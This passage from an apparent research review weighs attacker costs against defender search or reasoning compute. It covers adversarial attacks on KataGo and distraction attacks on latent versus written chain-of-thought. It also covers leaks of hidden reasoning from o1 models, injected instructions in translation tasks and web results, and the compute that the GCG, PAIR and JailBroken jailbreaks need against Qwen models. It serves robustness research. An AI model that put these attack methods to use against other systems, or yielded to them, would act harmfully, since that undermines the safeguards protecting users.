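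| Model | Kind of reasoning | Accuracy on original problems | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | Written | 77.3% | 61.4% |
| CODI | Latent | 56.0% | 3.9% |
| SIM-CoT | Latent | 42.7% | 0.9% |
| PCCoT | Latent | 48.3% | 1.1% |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.3% | 0.2% |
| RoT | Latent | 24.3% | 4.2% |

Numbers were especially disruptive. They appeared in 70% of the attacks on CODI and in less than 1% of those on Llama. Latent and written-reasoning models both did badly with images. On one set of questions, scores fell from 72.0% to 0.3% for the latent model LVR and from 42.0% to 8.7% for the written-reasoning model it was built from.

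To test whether the latent steps affected the answers, Chen and colleagues swapped them between original and attacked inputs. Replacing LVR's steps with zeros left its accuracy on the original images at 72.0%, so the steps seem to have had almost no effect. Giving it the steps from the original images didn't help it on the attacked ones either. Among the text models, CoLaR's accuracy on original problems fell from 27.3% to 1.0% when it received steps from the attacked versions, while RoT's barely changed.

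Written reasoning had a much stronger effect. Qwen3-0.6B, which writes out its steps, solved 32.3% of attacked problems using the reasoning it wrote for them, and 70.3% when the researchers gave it the reasoning it had written for the original versions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer written chain gives a model more chances to correct an early mistake.

All the text models were small, and the models that reasoned in latent steps were trained differently from those that reasoned in writing. The experiments also didn't vary the number of latent steps, so it is unclear whether more would help or hurt.

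### What hidden reasoning and better training can fix

Hiding the reasoning stops an attacker from reading a secret in it directly, but attackers can sometimes get the model to reveal that reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people tried to do this with o1-preview and o1-mini. Both models revealed their hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Hiding the reasoning also doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside software while reasoning. Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The calls weren't real, so the result only roughly indicates the risk. A real call could do harm before the model wrote its final answer, and preventing that would require checks on the calls themselves.

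Distraction and overlong reasoning affect the final answer whether or not anyone can read the steps, though better training may reduce them. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, gave models tasks such as translating a text that contained three stray notes resembling instructions. Reasoning made Qwen3 models that use their whole network for each token worse at ignoring the notes, up to the largest tested, with about 32 billion parameters. It helped all three Qwen3 models that use only part of their network for each token. The smallest of these has 30 billion parameters, so total size alone doesn't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning improved robustness by up to 15.5% without making the models worse at following instructions generally.

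Models could also learn when to stop reasoning. A fixed limit would be a poor substitute, since *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that extra reasoning began to hurt at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that much overlong reasoning wastes tokens but does no harm, so a method that mainly saves tokens may not stop models from abandoning correct answers.

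Training against known distractions doesn't guarantee protection against new ones, as KataGo's repeated retraining showed. If attackers can read the reasoning, training also has to make harmful tokens extremely rare. Assuming each token independently has the same probability of being harmful, that probability must be less than about one in 1.6 million to keep the chance of any harmful token below 1% over 16,000 tokens.

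## What attackers spend to keep up with more search or reasoning

A defence can be useful even if attackers can beat it, as long as doing so takes a lot of effort. Computer security specialists call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. For search and reasoning, the question is how much more effort an attacker needs when the defender doubles the computation.

Tseng and colleagues define two measures of robustness for Go programs. Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the program. Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. Nobody can calculate the first measure exactly, but the computation used to train any successful adversary is an upper limit. For a 50% win rate,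 the measure is at most the computation used to train the program itself, because an identical copy would win half the games.

### The adversary's search budget

The KataGo adversary predicts KataGo's replies using either KataGo's policy network alone or its whole search. With the policy network alone, about half of the adversary's 600 visits per move run KataGo's network, and the rest run the adversary's own. Wang and colleagues measured about 33 billion arithmetic operations per position for KataGo's network and 0.7 billion for the adversary's. The adversary's search therefore takes about as much computation as 306 KataGo visits, which is a thirteenth of what KataGo uses at 4,096 visits and less than a thirty-thousandth of what it uses at ten million.

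The gift, atari and passing adversaries won most of their games with 600 visits against KataGo's 512, but they used about 40% less computation. Even with 64 visits, they won 55% to 91% of their games.

Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the original cyclic adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. Going beyond 600 didn't help and may have hurt. Extra visits also didn't help the pass adversary against KataGo at eight visits, although modeling KataGo's search exactly helped it a great deal. A likely reason is that when the adversary's model leaves out KataGo's search, searching more only makes it better at beating an opponent that doesn't search.

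An attacker can find the right move by simulating only part of KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues re-examined the five positions in which the cyclic adversary had a win against KataGo at a million visits but lost it. When the adversary simulated ten visits for each of KataGo's turns, it found the right move in two of the positions. The third position took 100 visits, the fourth 10,000 and the last 100,000.

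Simulating 100 visits of KataGo's search adds roughly 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, or 6% of KataGo's own budget, so the first few repairs to the attack take much less computation than KataGo uses. The last repair, simulating 100,000 visits, adds about 60 million, or 60 times KataGo's budget. In full games between a weaker adversary and KataGo at 8,192 visits, partial simulation also tended to raise the adversary's win rate, but the trend was uneven, with only 48 games per setting.

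Wang and colleagues also suggest training a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves KataGo chooses after searching. This would take no more computation per move than the low-compute model. If it worked, a larger search would no longer make KataGo much harder to predict. The attacker would need the network's weights, which are public for KataGo but not for many commercial programs.

### What the Go attacks cost to train

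Both teams measure training compute in V100 GPU-days, each equal to one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. Training for most of the adversaries started from an earlier adversary, so the table lists the compute for the last stage and the total separately.

| Attack | Last stage (GPU-days) | Total (GPU-days) | Total as a share of the victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0.13% |
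| Original cyclic | 2,223 | 2,223 | 14% |
| Fine-tuned cyclic, May 2023 network | 1,155 | 3,378 | 13% |
| Specialised cyclic, December 2023 network | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% |
| Gift, December 2023 network | about 1,700 | 1,865 | 6% |
| Large-ring cyclic, May 2024 network | 293 | 3,671 | 9% |
| Ninth-round cyclic | 1,005 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Atari cyclic, same network | 1,237 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Passing cyclic, same network | 211 | 2,434 | 9% |
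| Cyclic, vision transformer | 409 | 2,632 | 467% |

The first two percentages use Wang and colleagues' estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later raised that estimate, which lowers the original cyclic attack's share from 14% to 10%. The 5% and 26% figures somewhat understate the attackers' share, because the compute counted for the network they attacked includes the compute used to train the adversaries it had trained against. Without that compute, the shares would be about 6% and 33%.

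For an attacker who already has an earlier adversary, the compute needed for the last stage of training matters more than the total. The large-ring attack needed only 293 extra GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train its victim. The attack on the transformer used 467% of its victim's training compute in total, but this is weak evidence that the defence worked, because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training and most of the attacker's total went into the original adversary.

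Training the adversary for longer had sharply diminishing returns against the undefended network. When KataGo used 4,096 visits and could not pass early, the cyclic adversary won 65% of games after 750 GPU-days of training, 94% after 1,206 and 96% after 2,223. Retraining KataGo increased the compute needed to beat it. From the trend in their results, Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. But that estimate assumes the attacker keeps improving the same attack, and the large-ring adversary later won 75% of its games against a newer network with far less compute.

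### What a doubling of search costs the attacker

KataGo's search increases the compute needed to train an adversary because the attacker has to run that search in every training game. The cyclic adversary used 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training but played less than 2% as many games, about one million compared with 57 million. Near the end of the adversary's training, KataGo searched with up to 131,072 visits per move.

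The atari adversary provides the most direct measurement of how much compute attackers need to keep up with more search. According to Tseng and colleagues, quadrupling the victim's search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the attacker's training compute, mostly because the games took more compute to play. At 4,096 visits the attack almost stopped working, and further training did not help.

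The more durable attacks needed much less extra compute to keep up with more search. The ninth-round adversary trained against at most 512 visits and still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Its win rate had fallen, but the attacker used no extra compute for those seven doublings in visits. Depending on the attack, keeping up with a doubling of search took anywhere from no extra compute to more than double the compute.

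Some attacks need no training. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. It won 45% of its games as White when KataGo played without search, but did badly once KataGo used four visits, which takes almost no computation.

### One-off costs and the cost of every move

An attacker finds an exploit once and can use it in any number of games, while a defender who relies on search pays for it on every move. If F is the cost of finding the exploit, s the cost of the extra search per move and m the number of moves the defender makes in a game, the defender has spent more than the attacker's training cost after

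F / (s · m)

games.

If KataGo makes 150 moves per game with ten million visits each, and each search takes one hour on a V100, it uses 6.25 GPU-days per game. Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, so KataGo's search would have used more compute than the training after about 356 games. With 100,000 visits per move, this would take about 35,600 games.

More search by KataGo raises the attacker's break-even point only modestly. Suppose that each win is worth one GPU-day to the attacker and a loss is worth nothing. When KataGo uses 4,096 visits per move, the adversary wins 97.3% of games, and the attacker recovers the compute used for training after about 2,285 games. At ten million visits, the adversary wins 72% of games, and the attacker needs about 3,088. KataGo's search over those 3,088 games uses about 19,300 GPU-days, compared with about six in the 4,096-visit case. The adversary's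 own search adds little to the attacker's compute.

This example favours the attacker in some ways. An attacker who can play only a few games may never gain enough to justify the training, and a defender might reserve large searches for important games. But the defender usually can't tell which opponents are attackers, so it has to run large searches in ordinary games too. Once an exploit is public, new attackers can skip the training, as people did when they learned the cyclic attack from published games.

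Most of the compute for retraining is also needed only once. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the defences took 282 GPU-days and training the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The longest round of defence took 85 GPU-days, about as much compute as 14 games at ten million visits. But new attacks kept working, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the overall balance seems to favour attackers.

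### Reading attacks on language models as price curves

Zaremba and colleagues plot many of their results with the model's reasoning on the horizontal axis, the attacker's effort on the vertical axis, and colour showing how often the attack succeeds. A line through points of the same colour shows how much effort the attacker needs to keep the same success rate as the model reasons for longer. If the line rises, the attacker needs more effort. If it is flat, longer reasoning doesn't change the effort needed, and if it becomes vertical, no amount of effort within the tested range is enough.

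The lines generally rise for the many-shot attacks on arithmetic, because longer attacks work more often and longer reasoning defeats them. They are closer to vertical in the test with several web results, because repeating the injected instruction made little difference once the model reasoned for long enough. They are roughly flat for the attacking program that rewords harmful requests, but unclear grading makes that result hard to interpret.

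These plots measure attacker effort as prompt length in one test, number of attempts in another and number of optimisation steps in a third. These take very different amounts of resources, so the plots can't give a single figure for how much more effort an attacker needs when the model's reasoning doubles. The human testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but the results table only numbers the levels from one to five, so it doesn't show how much extra computation produced that doubling.

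The soft-token attack is the one most like training a Go adversary. The researchers tuned the tokens on one set of problems, with the model reasoning at various lengths, and then tested them on new problems. The attacker therefore needs to tune the tokens only once, while longer reasoning takes extra compute on every prompt.

### Measuring attacks in computation

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare attacks by counting the arithmetic operations each one uses. Running a language model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. For each attack, they plot a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of harmful requests that have succeeded as the average computation used increases.

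One summary of the curve is the amount of computation at which half the requests have succeeded. If this doesn't happen within ten queries, the amount is recorded as infinite. A second summary, average efficiency, is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. It helps compare attacks that both stay below 50%, since one may still be much more productive than the other.

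The experiments covered ten models and three attacks. GCG uses a model's internals to find a string of characters that makes it comply. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request after each failure. JailBroken picks from eight ready-made tricks, such as role-play. The table gives the computation, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to reach a 50% success rate on 200 harmful requests against three sizes of Qwen2.5.

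| Parameters | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

GCG required 20 times as many resources against the largest model, but JailBroken required less than three times as many. JailBroken still succeeded on 94% of requests to that model within ten queries. Attackers can use it instead of GCG, so the increase in resources GCG requires offers little protection.

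Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to attack with JailBroken but easier to attack with GCG. JailBroken needed 24.5 trillion operations against the version with extra training, up from 21.2 trillion against the original. GCG failed to reach 50% success against the original but reached it against the version with extra training, using 189 trillion operations. The compute JailBroken needed against that version also varied about fivefold between types of harmful request.

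Ehghaghi and colleagues did not vary how long the models reasoned, so their results do not show how much more computation an attacker needs when reasoning length doubles either. Their method could measure this if it counted the attacker's and the target model's computation separately. It currently adds the computation the target uses to answer to the attack's total, so a model that wrote twice as much would seem to take more computation to attack even if the attacks worked just as often. Separate counts would show whether longer reasoning makes the attacker do more work or only makes the defender use more computation per answer.

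### Tests that hold one side fixed

In most of these experiments, either the attacker or the defender stays fixed. When researchers give KataGo more search against an existing adversary, the adversary can't retrain, so the results may overstate how much search protects KataGo. When they train a new adversary, KataGo's network stays fixed, although a real developer might notice the losses and respond. Zaremba and colleagues' many-shot attacks don't adapt to the model. Adaptive attackers have often beaten defences that looked strong against fixed attacks.

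The training compute figures are also only upper limits on what an attacker needs. The large-ring adversary needed about a quarter as much extra training as the specialised one, yet did better against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. Progress is hard to predict, since the original cyclic adversary began to beat KataGo when KataGo used large searches only late in the adversary's training.

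A better test would be to train a new adversary for each search budget until it reached the same win rate, and record the compute used. This would take a very large amount of compute at high budgets. The atari adversary took about 1,400 GPU-days to train with at most 512 victim visits. If training compute grew in proportion to the victim's search, the same training at 65,536 visits would take about 180,000 GPU-days, more than four times the estimated compute used to train the May 2024 KataGo network.
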